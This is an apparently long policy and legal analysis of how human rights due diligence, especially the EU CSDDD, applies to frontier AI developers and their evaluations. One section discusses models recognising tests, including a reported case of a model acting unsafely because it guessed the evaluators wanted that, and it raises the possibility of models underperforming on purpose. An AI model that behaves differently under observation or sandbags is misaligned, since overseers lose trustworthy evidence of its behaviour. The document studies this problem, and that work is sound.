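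*UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) tested the opinions that four chatbots express, using 1,124 questions covering all 30 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The researchers judged 42.1 per cent of Grok's answers contrary to the Declaration, 35.8 per cent of Gemini's, 11.2 per cent of ChatGPT's and 10.2 per cent of those from Fanar, a Qatari model. Fanar's figure makes it look better than it should, because another 12.5 per cent of its answers were refusals or otherwise impossible to mark.

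Some of these judgements are firmer than others. ChatGPT said the state should accept a death-row prisoner's offer to take part in medical experiments, and the markers objected that consent has no legal standing in that situation. They also marked down three models for agreeing that police might patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily on the basis of crime statistics, a judgement many lawyers would dispute. The same two people wrote the questions and marked the answers. Raad and colleagues describe the questions as a stress test and warn against reading the percentages as rates of failure in ordinary use.

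Such scores also depend on how the tester asks the questions. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, each in eight languages. On a scale from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse), GPT-3.5 averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Answers also shifted when the model had to write a paragraph instead of picking a number, or when the researchers told it to act as a defender of government authority. A single score in English is therefore poor evidence about a model. But the variation could itself be a finding, since Hindi and Spanish speakers may be getting quite different advice.

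### From a dangerous ability to a right

None of these tests covers the most severe harms. For those, it is easier to start with the dangerous-capability tests that developers already run and work out which rights the results concern.

*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to address catastrophes and human rights in one document. It was written to accompany a voluntary risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It advises developers to list the ways people could misuse a system and provides a scale for rating impacts up to the catastrophic. It also recommends human rights due diligence and goes through the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with questions, such as how an AI system's "algorithmic decisions" could affect the right to life, or how someone could use the system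 for surveillance.

Barrett and colleagues argue that protecting human rights is a critical part of reducing catastrophic risk, and that catastrophes often fall hardest on disadvantaged people. But they connect rights and catastrophic risk only in general terms, and do not ask which right any item on the list of misuses threatens. Their question about the right to life concerns decisions that the system makes, which would cover software that allocates hospital beds but not a person who kills with a model's help. ICAAD (2025), a human rights organisation that worked with the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, still found that most lists of AI harms did not explicitly connect the harms to rights, and proposed a framework that maps ten rights against particular harms.

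Connecting a test result about biological weapons to a human rights risk takes a few steps. Suppose an uplift study finds that the model helps novices complete a difficult laboratory procedure. The study covers only this first step. The developer then asks who might want that help, which includes a few people who wish to kill. If one of them succeeded, the victims would lose their lives, which Article 3 of the Declaration protects.

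The right at risk in a cyberattack depends on the target. Suppose testers build a copy of a hospital's network, fill it with invented patient records and tell a model to break in. If the model copies the records, the result concerns privacy, which Article 12 protects. If it can also switch off intensive care equipment, the result concerns the right to life. An ordinary cyber evaluation might report only that the model took control of the network. Testers who want evidence about rights should decide in advance whose data and equipment the practice network represents.

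| Test | What the testers observe | Right at risk | What else must happen before anyone is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift study on pathogens | Novices with the model succeed more often | Life | Someone wants to kill, obtains materials and completes the remaining stages |
| Attack on a practice hospital network | The model copies records or disables equipment | Privacy, life | Someone directs it at a real hospital with similar defences |
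| Attempt to extract training data | The model reproduces a real person's details | Privacy | Someone makes a similar request |
| Same job application under two names | The scores differ | Non-discrimination | An employer relies on the scores |

The last column shows how much inference is needed to connect each test's result to a harm. When a model reproduces someone's medical history, the harm has almost happened already. The pathogen study needs the most inference because its result is furthest from an actual death, but it concerns the gravest harm in the table. A developer that wanted only strong evidence would test for leaks and bias but not for pathogen risks.

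### Who uses the model, and where?

Human rights specialists reasonably object that the same output can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. Raman and colleagues make this point about their own results. A model that fails to correct a false claim about tax policy may do much less damage than one that fails to correct a false claim about a minority. They conclude that their measures might not transfer to medicine, law or schools without substantial changes.

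A newspaper choosing a headline tool needs to evaluate only its own use, so the result does not have to hold anywhere else. A frontier developer, however, sells one model for thousands of uses. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) suggests that the developer define the model's general purpose, list types of deployment, and ask which rights each one would promote or weaken. A model for writing legal texts might help judges reach decisions or help officials draft legislation, and the rights at stake would differ. This method gives the developer a manageable set of tests, but it will miss uses that nobody put on the list.

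Developers could also test a model's general abilities while customers assess the risks in their own settings. The EU AI Act already requires some organisations that use high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights. Such assessments make sense for a bank or a welfare office, but they don't address deliberate misuse, because a person planning an attack will not carry one out. Only the developer can look for that danger beforehand.

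The objection is also weakest for the most severe harms. Whether a recruitment score is unfair depends on the job, the applicants and the employer's other checks, but working instructions for spreading a lethal disease are dangerous almost regardless of who has them or in which country.

### Disasters too rare to count

Raman and colleagues could estimate likelihood by counting bad headlines, but nobody can estimate the likelihood of an AI-assisted pandemic by counting cases. A low count of bad answers in a test doesn't necessarily mean the risk is low. If a model gives no dangerous answer in 1,000 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, ten million similar requests would produce about 30,000 dangerous answers.

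Barrett and colleagues advise developers not to ignore a scenario just because they cannot yet measure its probability, especially if the impact could be catastrophic. This is sensible, but it doesn't help developers decide how much weight to give the scenario.

Uplift studies can give a developer a rough estimate of how much its model changes the risk of an attack. An attacker has to get through several stages, and to get the chance of overall success, you multiply the chances of passing each stage. If 2 of 40 volunteers complete one stage with a search engine and 10 of 40 complete it with the model, the model has raised the chance at that stage from 5 to 25 per cent. If the chances at the other stages stay the same, overall success becomes five times as likely, whatever the original chance was. The developer still does not know how many people will try or whether real attackers resemble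 the volunteers, and with groups of only 40, the true multiple could be quite different.

That may well be enough to justify action for a company following the UN Principles, which put the most severe harms first. A company following the OECD's guidance, which also considers likelihood, would have to guess the number of attackers and defend that guess.

### Harms that fit no single right

Some of the harms people fear from advanced AI have no identifiable victims, unlike a leak of medical records. If a few companies came to control the models, chips and data centres that an economy depends on, everyone else might lose influence over their own lives without anyone suffering a specific violation. The Declaration's rights to take part in government, to work and to privacy are relevant, but none covers the whole problem.

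Testing can reveal some risks to human rights. Evaluators could check whether a model will help an official draw up a list of dissidents to watch, or write thousands of false messages to keep people from voting. Those results directly concern privacy and political participation. But questioning a model will not reveal who owns the data centres.

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that the AI Act's assessments do not cover every cloud contract, data-centre investment or partnership between companies. It proposes borrowing their method, which is to identify the groups affected, describe foreseeable impacts and reconsider a deployment whose risks nobody can control. This is a reasonable way to handle economic power, but it involves studying markets and contracts, and a model evaluation would contribute very little. A developer with excellent test results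 could therefore still have neglected a serious harm.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently in a test because it recognises the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a paper partly written by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. It asked them to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each company's family of closed models, the newest scored highest, so the problem is likely to get worse.

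Li and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests when asked directly, but a model carrying out a task may not consider whether it is being tested. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, the models' written reasoning showed suspicion of a test in 19 per cent of the dangerous tasks that needed a single response and 6 per cent of those carried out step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounted for most of these cases. It acted unsafely in 24 per cent of episodes when it showed suspicion and 39 per cent when it did not.

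That gap suggests tests could make a model look safer than it is. Yet the researchers found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that it might be right to refuse, but guessed that the evaluators wanted the hazardous pour done and went ahead with it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews similarly mixed findings. When researchers altered models' internal signals for being tested, the size and direction of the change in behaviour varied between models. When they inserted or removed written remarks about a test, the answers of openly available reasoning models hardly changed.

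How much a model's awareness of being tested weakens the evidence depends on the kind of test. A model that completes a dangerous laboratory plan has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. A failure is less informative, because the model might have underperformed deliberately. Tests of harmful tendencies can mislead in either direction, because a model might behave well when it thinks it is being watched or badly when it thinks the simulation is harmless.

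*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that developers should narrow their safety claims once they know that a model behaves differently under test. They could justifiably say that "the model did not deceive users in these tests", but not that "the model does not deceive users". In a due diligence assessment, a developer could report how often the model's reasoning mentioned a test and whether its behaviour differed in those cases. Without those figures, a supervisor could not tell whether a model that passed was safe or had behaved well only because it recognised the test.

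## Which frontier developers do the due diligence laws cover?

Due diligence laws cover companies based on their staff and sales, not on what their models can do. When the EU directive takes effect in July 2029, it will almost certainly apply to Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, very probably to OpenAI and probably to Anthropic. It will not cover Mistral, the best-known European developer, unless Mistral grows enormously.

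### The thresholds

| Law | Home companies | Foreign companies | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSDDD, as amended in 2026 | More than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion turnover worldwide | More than €1.5 billion turnover inside the EU | 26 July 2029 |
| France, 2017 act | At least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, including subsidiaries | Only through a French subsidiary that is large enough itself | 2017 |
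| Germany, LkSG as passed in 2021 | At least 1,000 employees in Germany (3,000 in the first year) | A branch with at least 1,000 employees in Germany | 2023 |
| Norway, Transparency Act | Two of these three: sales of 70 million kroner, assets of 35 million kroner, 50 employees | The same, if the company sells in Norway and is liable to tax there | July 2022 |
| United Kingdom, planned | Turnover above £350 million | No bill yet | No date yet |

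The EU's thresholds were much lower until the Omnibus I Directive, when the law covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million of turnover. The EU justified the change in the preamble by saying that the largest companies have the most influence over their value chains, the greatest impact on human rights and the most resources for due diligence. That is plausible for a supermarket chain, whose influence over farms grows with its orders, but much less so for an AI developer, whose model may become dangerous before it earns much money.

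The directive is also stricter with foreign companies than with European ones, because foreign companies face only the turnover test. An American developer with 2,000 employees and €2 billion in annual EU turnover is in scope, but a French developer with the same figures is not, because it has too few employees.

A separate rule covers companies that earn more than €75 million in royalties from franchises or licences in the EU, if their turnover also exceeds €275 million. The agreements must create a common identity and uniform business methods, as fast-food franchises do, so an ordinary licence to use a model would not count.

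### How the EU counts staff, groups and years

Part-time workers count in proportion to their hours, and agency workers count as if the company employed them directly. Data labellers employed by an outside contractor generally would not count, even if thousands of them worked on one model.

The directive also covers a company that is too small on its own if the combined figures of the group it heads are large enough. Google's AI laboratory could therefore have no sales and still be part of a group in scope, because Alphabet's advertising and cloud revenue counts. But a group includes only companies that the parent controls, so Microsoft's minority stake in OpenAI does not make OpenAI part of Microsoft's group. Mistral is likewise not part of the group of ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, which bought about 11 per cent of Mistral in 2025.

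Amazon and Google have invested large sums in Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before offering shares to the public, its strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting shares. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to be a subsidiary of either company. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters and could count as Anthropic's ultimate parent. That might change which legal entity has to comply, but it would hardly change the size of the group.

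Member states must apply the amended directive from 26 July 2029, a year after the transposition deadline. Companies will report on their due diligence for financial years that start in 2030 or later.

A company must also meet the conditions in two consecutive financial years. For a foreign company, the relevant turnover is that of the year before the last financial year. On the most natural reading, a foreign developer with calendar-year accounts will be in scope in July 2029 if its EU turnover exceeded €1.5 billion in both 2026 and 2027. The first year that matters for Anthropic, 2026, is nearly over. On the same reading, a foreign developer that first passed the threshold in 2030 would not come into scope until 2033.

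### Developer by developer

SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinationals, compiles the *CSDDD Datahub* (2025), a public database of companies that meet the EU thresholds. Its *Updated Datahub shows 1,400 corporate groups covered by weakened CSDDD* puts the total after the 2026 cuts at 2,907 companies in 1,447 corporate groups. Of these groups, 974 are from the EU and 182 are from the US, more than from any other country outside the EU.

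| Developer | Evidence | Likely position in July 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SOMO lists Alphabet, with four EU companies | In scope |
| Microsoft | SOMO lists it, with 15 EU companies | In scope |
| Meta | SOMO lists it, with two EU companies | In scope |
| Amazon | SOMO lists it, with six EU companies | In scope |
| OpenAI | Not in SOMO's list; very large worldwide revenue | Very probably in scope |
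| Anthropic | Not in SOMO's list; revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 | Probably in scope |
| SpaceX, owner of Grok | Not in SOMO's list; EU revenue unknown | Unclear |
| Mistral | Far fewer than 5,000 employees | Out of scope |
| Tencent | SOMO lists it, with two games companies | In scope |
| Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance | Not in SOMO's list under these names | Unclear, though ByteDance owns TikTok, which has a large European business |
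| DeepSeek, Moonshot | They give away model weights, which earns no turnover | Probably out of scope |

A company's absence from the list is weak evidence that it is out of scope. SOMO warns that most companies do not report how much they earn in the EU. It lists some foreign groups because their EU subsidiaries' combined revenues exceed the threshold. This method can overstate EU turnover if, for example, an Irish subsidiary also sells to customers in Africa or the Middle East, and understate it if an American company sells directly to a German customer. These errors don't matter for a company as large as Amazon, but they could easily keep a developer that runs its European sales from California off the list. SOMO also lists some groups under the name of a holding company, and its last full update, in April 2026, used the latest accounts available then.

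Tencent is in scope because of the video game makers Supercell and Riot Games. But the directive applies to a company's operations in general, so Tencent's due diligence would have to include its AI models. Meta is in scope because of its advertising revenue. Both would remain in scope even if they gave all their models away.

### The arithmetic for Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic is the clearest example of how a developer can grow large enough for the directive to cover it. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports from the company's October filing that Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $1.16 billion a year earlier. It also cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had told investors it earned $16.8 billion in the third quarter. If that is right, the nine-month total is $33.1 billion.

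*Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), an item on the Chinese financial news site Eastmoney, reports that about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States. If that share held in 2026, Anthropic earned about $11 billion abroad in nine months.

At $1.15 to the euro, the EU threshold is about $1.7 billion. Anthropic would already have passed it if about 16 per cent of its foreign revenue came from the EU, or about 32 per cent using only the first-half figures from the filing. The EU is a large market for business software, so 16 per cent looks easy to reach, and three months of sales are still to be added.

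The foreign share of revenue may have changed as the company grew, and nobody outside the company knows how much of it comes from the EU rather than from Britain, Japan, India or elsewhere.

Eastmoney also reports that about 47 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google. When a German bank uses Anthropic's model through Amazon's cloud, it is unclear whether Anthropic has made a sale in Germany or to an American company. The directive defines turnover as the revenue in a foreign company's accounts, but the definition does not specify where a sale through an intermediary takes place. If supervisors ignored all partner sales, and those sales were spread evenly across countries, the EU would have to account for about 30 per cent of Anthropic's remaining foreign revenue for Anthropic to reach the turnover threshold. Anthropic would then be much closer to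 the threshold, at least for 2026.

OpenAI would reach the threshold with a smaller share of its sales in the EU. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that annualised revenue had passed $20 billion. At that rate, less than 9 per cent would be enough, and given ChatGPT's popularity with consumers, OpenAI's EU share is very probably higher.

SpaceX is harder to judge. The group test would count European subscriptions to its Starlink satellite internet service, advertising on X, and sales of Grok. Whether the total exceeds €1.5 billion depends mostly on Starlink, which has little to do with the risks of an AI model.

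### Who comes under the national laws?

The German and French laws set their thresholds by number of employees, which suits manufacturers and retailers better than AI developers. Amazon employs tens of thousands of people in Germany, mostly in warehouses, so the LkSG covers its larger German companies. But the duties fall on those companies, while the American parent trains the models. Mistral is based in France but has far too few employees for the French act to apply.

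Norway's act could reach much smaller developers. Its sales threshold of 70 million kroner is only about €6 million, and a parent counts its subsidiaries' figures along with its own. A foreign developer would rarely be too small, so the main obstacle is the tax condition. A company that sells subscriptions to Norwegians over the internet but has no taxable business in Norway would normally fall outside the act.

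The British threshold of £350 million is also low for this industry. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned about that much every four days. The bill's reach will depend largely on whether it counts worldwide or British turnover. The UK's Modern Slavery Act of 2015, which requires companies to publish a statement about forced labour, counts the worldwide turnover of any company that does business in the country. A due diligence law with the same rule would apply to nearly every large frontier developer with a British office.

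The thresholds in Germany and France may rise, because the Omnibus I Directive allows member states to change the scope of their existing laws to match the EU's. The directive also lets them cover smaller companies, because it bars them from diverging on the core due diligence duties but not on the thresholds.

### American pressure for an exemption

The United States has pressed the EU to exempt American companies from the directive. In March 2025 Senator Bill Hagerty introduced the PROTECT USA Act, which would bar companies important to the national interest from complying with foreign due diligence rules. In October 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, and Qatar's energy minister urged EU leaders to repeal the directive or remove its most burdensome parts, including its application to foreign companies.

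Between these two events, the EU committed in a joint statement with the United States on 21 August 2025 to try to keep the directive from unduly restricting transatlantic trade. It promised to propose changes to the rules on civil liability and climate plans. It also agreed to work on American concerns about applying the directive to companies from countries with good regulation of their own.

The Omnibus I Directive delivered much of this. It ended the EU-wide liability regime and dropped the requirement for climate plans. The maximum fine is now 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whereas the old text required a maximum of at least 5 per cent, according to *Omnibus I*, a summary by the law firm Clifford Chance. But the directive raised the turnover threshold for all companies instead of exempting American companies or those from countries with comparable laws.

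An exemption for American companies may come up again before 2029. It would especially weaken the directive's coverage of AI, because seven of the developers in the table above are American. Without them, the directive would apply to Tencent and perhaps a few other Chinese companies, but to no Western frontier developer.

The promise about good regulation is also vague. The United States has no general federal law on human rights due diligence, so American negotiators would have to rely on other rules. A developer might cite California's AI law, for example, which would be reasonable for catastrophic risks from its models but weak for the treatment of its data labellers.

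### Powerful models from small companies

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Its worldwide revenue in the first half of 2025 was $1.16 billion. If a third of that came from abroad, its EU revenue was only part of a sum below $400 million. Anthropic would therefore have been well below today's EU threshold when it first judged such safeguards necessary.

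Money from investors does not count toward the threshold either, because it is not turnover. Dina reports that Anthropic has raised $141.1 billion in total. A new laboratory could raise a few billion dollars, hire 300 researchers and train a frontier model before it had any customers. A developer that publishes its model's weights may have millions of European users but almost no European sales.

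There may be few companies in this position, because training a frontier model costs so much that most developers either belong to a giant company or need large revenues soon. Turnover is also easy to verify from accounts, and a company can work out in advance whether it is likely to be in scope. But even one developer outside the law could cause the kind of harm that matters most here. Laws written for AI reduce this problem by also using the computing power spent on training to decide which developers they cover.

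Small developers may face some due diligence through larger companies. Under the directive, a company must also consider its suppliers, including those that help design or develop its services. Amazon's suppliers include the developers whose models it sells access to through its cloud business. Amazon may ask a supplier with fewer than 5,000 employees for information only if it cannot reasonably get it another way. Test results for a new model usually meet that condition because only the developer has them. A developer would avoid this scrutiny if it did not sell through a large company, or if it let people download its model directly.

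The European Commission must review the thresholds by 26 July 2031. It must consider whether to return to 1,000 employees and €450 million, and whether to include companies in high-risk sectors whatever their size. Frontier AI would be an obvious candidate, but adding it would require new legislation, and the review will come two years after the directive starts to apply.

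## Does the EU directive reach harm done by people who use a model?

The directive probably covers harm from a model that leaks personal data, and almost certainly covers harm a model causes while its developer is testing it. It probably does not cover harm by a private user who gets a model's help with a weapon, although that is the danger many frontier evaluations test for. Harm by a customer who uses a model for surveillance falls somewhere in between. Most of the argument depends on the phrases "chain of activities", which the directive defines narrowly, and "own operations", which it does not define.

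### Which harms to people count

The definitions here are from Article 3 as amended in 2026, in EUR-Lex's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the consolidated text in the EU's online law database. An "adverse human rights impact" is an impact on persons that results from the abuse of a human right. A right can qualify in two ways.

Harm done by people who use a model may be on the list in the directive's annex, which has 16 entries. Many concern work, such as fair pay, forced labour, child labour and trade unions, and the last two concern environmental damage and land. The list also includes the right to life, the right to liberty and security, freedom of thought, and privacy, along with protection from unlawful attacks on a person's reputation. Most of the dangers that frontier evaluations test for threaten at least one of these rights.

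A right that is not on the list may still qualify under a residual clause. The right must come from one of the treaties the annex names, which are the two main UN covenants, the Convention on the Rights of the Child and the core labour conventions. The clause also requires that a company be capable of abusing the right, that the abuse directly impair an interest the treaty protects, and that the company could reasonably have foreseen the risk, given its business, its sector and where it operates.

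Suppose a model marks down loan applicants with foreign names. The annex's entry on unequal treatment covers only employment, so a complaint would have to rely on the residual clause and the general ban on discrimination in the UN Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The complaint would probably meet the foreseeability requirement, because researchers have documented bias in scoring tools for years. Bueno, Bernaz and colleagues (2024) point out in *The EU Directive on Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence (CSDDD)* that complaints about freedom of expression also have to rely on the residual clause.

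The definition does not require foreseeability for listed rights, so a developer could not argue that a threat to life falls outside it because nobody expected the threat. The developer could still argue that it had no duty to prevent an unexpected threat, since that duty applies to impacts that a company identified or should have identified.

Bueno and colleagues warn that the word "abuse" could raise the threshold for what counts as an impact, because lawyers associate it with a state's breach of its duties. The preamble to the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) states only that the word should be interpreted in line with international human rights law. A company that secretly records its staff has clearly abused their right to privacy. It is much less clear whether a subscriber who kills someone with a chatbot's help has committed an "abuse" that the chatbot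 company must look for.

### Whose activities count

Under Article 8, the harm must arise from the operations of the company, its subsidiaries or, within the chain of activities, its business partners.

The chain has an upstream and a downstream part. The upstream part covers partners that help produce the company's goods or provide its services, including by designing or developing them. For a frontier developer, these would be the firms that supply or label data, make chips or run data centres.

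Downstream, the directive's chain of activities covers only the distribution, transport and storage of a product, and only where a partner does these things for the company or on its behalf. The Commission's *Frequently asked questions*, published in July 2024, gives the example of a shop that sells a manufacturer's clothes. The shop's treatment of its staff could fall within the chain, but what customers do while wearing the clothes would not.

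Frontier models fit the directive's definition of a chain of activities badly. Most people reach them through an app or a connection to the developer's servers, which looks like a service, and the downstream part of the definition mentions only products. Under Recital 26, the chain should not include downstream partners' activities related to a company's services, so a cloud company that resells access to a model would probably fall outside it. A developer that publishes its model's weights offers something closer to a product, and a website that hosts the files might be storing and distributing them on its behalf. Even then, the chain would cover only the hosting, not what people do with the files after downloading them.

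A bank that pays for a model is a business partner of the developer, because the two have a commercial agreement. But the directive covers a partner's operations only where they are related to the company's chain of activities, and using a model is not distributing, transporting or storing it. A private subscriber is probably not a business partner, because the definition refers to an "entity". The definition also mentions entities "to which the company provides services pursuant to point (g)", which defines the chain of activities. Since point (g) includes no services to customers, the phrase looks like a leftover from an earlier draft, and recital 26 makes it hard to base an argument on it.

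The directive also excludes a product's distribution, transport and storage from the chain of activities once a government has authorised the product's export under the EU's controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Those controls can cover surveillance software.

### How customers' use dropped out

The Commission's proposal of February 2022 applied to the whole value chain, though only within "established business relationships". Holly, of the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warned in *Will the EU turn a blind eye to human rights impacts* that member states were pushing back strongly against any coverage of what happens after a product leaves the company. Holly argued that leaving this out would make the law lag behind companies that already examine such harm.

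The Council, which represents the governments, replaced the term "value chain" with "chain of activities". A note by the Council of the EU (2022) records that some delegations still had concerns about the new definition in late November. The position ministers adopted on 1 December leaves out the use of a company's products and the provision of services, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Council adopts general approach on corporate sustainability due diligence directive*. The law firm Clifford Chance's *Council of the EU adopts negotiating position* (2023) describes this as a move away from a "full life-cycle" approach.

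The Parliament adopted a wider text on 1 June 2023 (European Parliament, *Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence*, 2023). FIDH's *Downstream value chain in the European directive on due diligence for companies* (2023), a comparison by an international federation of human rights groups, shows that the Parliament's text added the sale of products and services. But even this text did not mention their use.

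| Text | Downstream activities covered | Whose activities | Use by customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, February 2022 | The whole value chain | Established business relationships | Included |
| Council, December 2022 | Distribution, transport, storage and waste management of products | Business partners | Left out |
| Parliament, June 2023 | The same activities plus sale, for products and services | Entities involved in the company's activities | Not named |
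| Final directive, 2024 | Distribution, transport and storage of products | Business partners acting for the company | Not named |

The final definition is close to the Council's but narrower in one respect, because it also drops waste management. The preamble also follows the Council's wording. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a table of the three texts, shows that governments replaced "value chains" with "supply chains" in a sentence about the OECD's guidance, and the final preamble uses "supply chains".

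In a letter of December 2023, while negotiators were finishing the text, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2023) asked them to explicitly require due diligence on harm from the design, sale, deployment and use of technology, whether by the company or by others. Its main example was spyware, but it also listed generative AI tools among the products whose makers fail to check their customers. It argued that technology companies keep updating and securing their products long after selling them, and so can reasonably go on looking for harm. That argument applies even more strongly to a developer that runs the model on its own servers.

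The negotiators did not add any of this. A developer's lawyer could cite the letter as evidence that the law does not cover use, since its writers asked for that coverage because they feared the law would lack it. *Corporate Environmental and Climate Due Diligence and Reporting in the EU* (Van den Berghe, Riccardi and colleagues, 2026), a more recent analysis by two environmental law organisations, also finds that the downstream definition leaves important gaps for harm from the use, sale and disposal of products. Both organisations want broad coverage, so they had reason to find it in the text if they could.

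All this is good evidence about the chain of activities, but weaker evidence about a company's own operations, which all three institutions covered throughout.

### The own-operations argument

BSR, which advises companies on sustainability, reads the directive more broadly, as covering harm from a product if the harm is connected to the company's own operations. Its examples include how a company designs an AI system to deal with biased results or privacy breaches, and the sale of surveillance software to buyers likely to use it for persecution. BSR wrote before the 2026 amendments, but these did not change the definition of the chain of activities or the relevant list of measures.

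BSR relies on the European Commission's *Directive on Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Frequently asked questions*. On harm from the use of products or services, the Commission says companies must identify "adverse impacts linked to their own operations" and make necessary changes, including to the design of those products or services.

The text of the directive gives some support to the reading that it covers harm done by a model's users. Article 8 covers harm "arising from" a company's operations, wherever it occurs. If a factory pollutes a river, the illness of a family living 50 kilometres downstream arises from the factory's operations. Training a model, choosing its safeguards and releasing it are likewise things the developer does itself. Article 10 also lists changes to a company's "design and distribution practices" among the measures for preventing harm. The directive also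 counts as stakeholders people whose rights a company's "products, services and operations" could directly affect.

Another argument applies to hosted models. Under Recital 24, the directive should cover harm generated in the "provision of services" in companies' own operations. When someone types a question into a chatbot, the developer's computers produce the answer, which arguably makes answering part of the developer's own operations. The rule that keeps downstream services out of the chain of activities concerns what business partners do, so it does not exclude what the developer does in providing the service.

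But the design argument is inconclusive, because Article 10 may mention "design practices" only to address harm to workers and miners, not to the people who buy the product. A fashion company that changes a design late may force a supplier's workers onto night shifts, and a phone maker's design determines how much cobalt must be mined.

The wider reading could also make the downstream limit pointless. Every harmful product has a designer, including cars, pesticides and cigarettes. If harm from use always counted as harm from design, legislators would have had little reason to argue over which downstream activities to list. Courts generally avoid interpretations that leave part of a law without effect.

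Article 10 tells a company to consider whether a harm may be caused by the company alone, by the company jointly with a subsidiary or business partner, or only by a business partner in the chain. The list omits harm that a developer causes jointly with a private user. It concerns the choice of measures, so it does not strictly limit which harms count, but the omission suggests that legislators were not thinking of such cases.

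The Commission's explanation does not settle the matter, because it does not bind courts and the phrase "linked to their own operations" could be read as limiting the duty as easily as extending it. The Commission is now preparing formal guidelines. Its questionnaire, a completed copy of which appears in Accountancy Europe's *Open Public Consultation on the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive Guidelines* (2026), asks whether the guidelines should include examples of adverse impacts. An example about an AI developer would strongly influence supervisors, though the EU's Court of Justice would have the final say on what the directive means.

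The two readings can be partly reconciled if the limit on the chain determines whose conduct a company must investigate, and "own operations" determines which of its own decisions it must examine. A developer would then have to ask whether it had built or sold something dangerous, but would not have to audit its customers. This compromise is easiest to defend where the product itself does the harm in ordinary use, and harder to defend the more the harm depends on somebody else's decision. The four cases that follow differ mainly in how far the harm depends on such a decision.

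### A model that leaks personal data

Suppose a developer trains a model on web pages, including a forum where a woman described her illness under her own name. A stranger later asks the model about her, and it reveals her diagnosis.

The own-operations reading is clearly stronger when a model discloses personal data in answer to a stranger's question. The developer collected the data, put it into the model and ran the computers that disclosed it, and the stranger did nothing except ask. Even someone who rejected the broader argument about design would find it hard to call this harm downstream. Privacy is on the annex's list, so the residual clause does not matter here.

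The argument that the directive covers a model's leak of someone's diagnosis remains fairly strong if the developer published the weights and the leak took place on a stranger's own computer. The developer would then have distributed a file from which people could recover the diagnosis. The argument would be harder to make if an expert had spent weeks extracting the data, but the developer would still have put the data in the model.

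A court would look mainly at how the data got into the model, what the developer did to remove it and how easily it came out. The annex prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy, so the court would also ask whether the developer had a lawful basis for using the data under EU data protection law. If that law imposes more specific duties that conflict with the directive's, those duties prevail.

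### A customer who uses a model for surveillance

Suppose a security agency pays for access to a general-purpose model, feeds in thousands of intercepted messages and asks which senders are organising protests. The police then arrest the people the model identifies.

The chain of activities does not help the protesters, because the agency is using the model, not distributing it. They would have to argue that the developer's decision to sell was part of its own operations, as BSR argues for surveillance software. Article 10's mention of "distribution practices" supports this argument. So does recital 25, under which exporters should take their due diligence findings into account when complying with export controls. The EU's controls on surveillance technology deal largely with what buyers will do with it, so an exporter's due diligence would have little to contribute if harm from use never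 counted.

The protesters' argument is stronger when the developer hosts the model. FIDH describes contracts that Airbus won in 2021 to provide aerial surveillance over the Mediterranean for Frontex, the EU's border agency. A company that provides such a service carries out surveillance as part of its own business, unlike one that sells a camera. A developer that uses its own servers to analyze intercepted messages is arguably closer to the surveillance provider, although it would reply that it only processed what its customer sent.

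The answer depends heavily on what the developer knew. If the agency signed up like any other customer and hid its purpose, the narrow reading is stronger, because the developer made no particular decision that led to the arrests. If the developer adapted the model for the agency, or kept serving the agency after credible reports of persecution, the own-operations reading is stronger. A court would want to see the contract, any custom work for the agency, the warnings the developer received, how much it could see of the agency's requests, and what it did about them.

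Other law may apply even if the directive does not. Holly reports that the Paris Court of Appeal confirmed the indictment of the French company Amesys and two of its executives for complicity in torture, because it had supplied surveillance technology to the Gaddafi regime in Libya. However, a criminal charge like this would come after the harm and would not require a company to look for the risk beforehand.

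### A user who gets help with a weapon

In the third case, a private subscriber persuades a model to help design a pathogen. The annex lists the right to life, and the directive covers potential harm, so even before anyone had died, a supervisor might ask whether the developer had to consider this danger at all.

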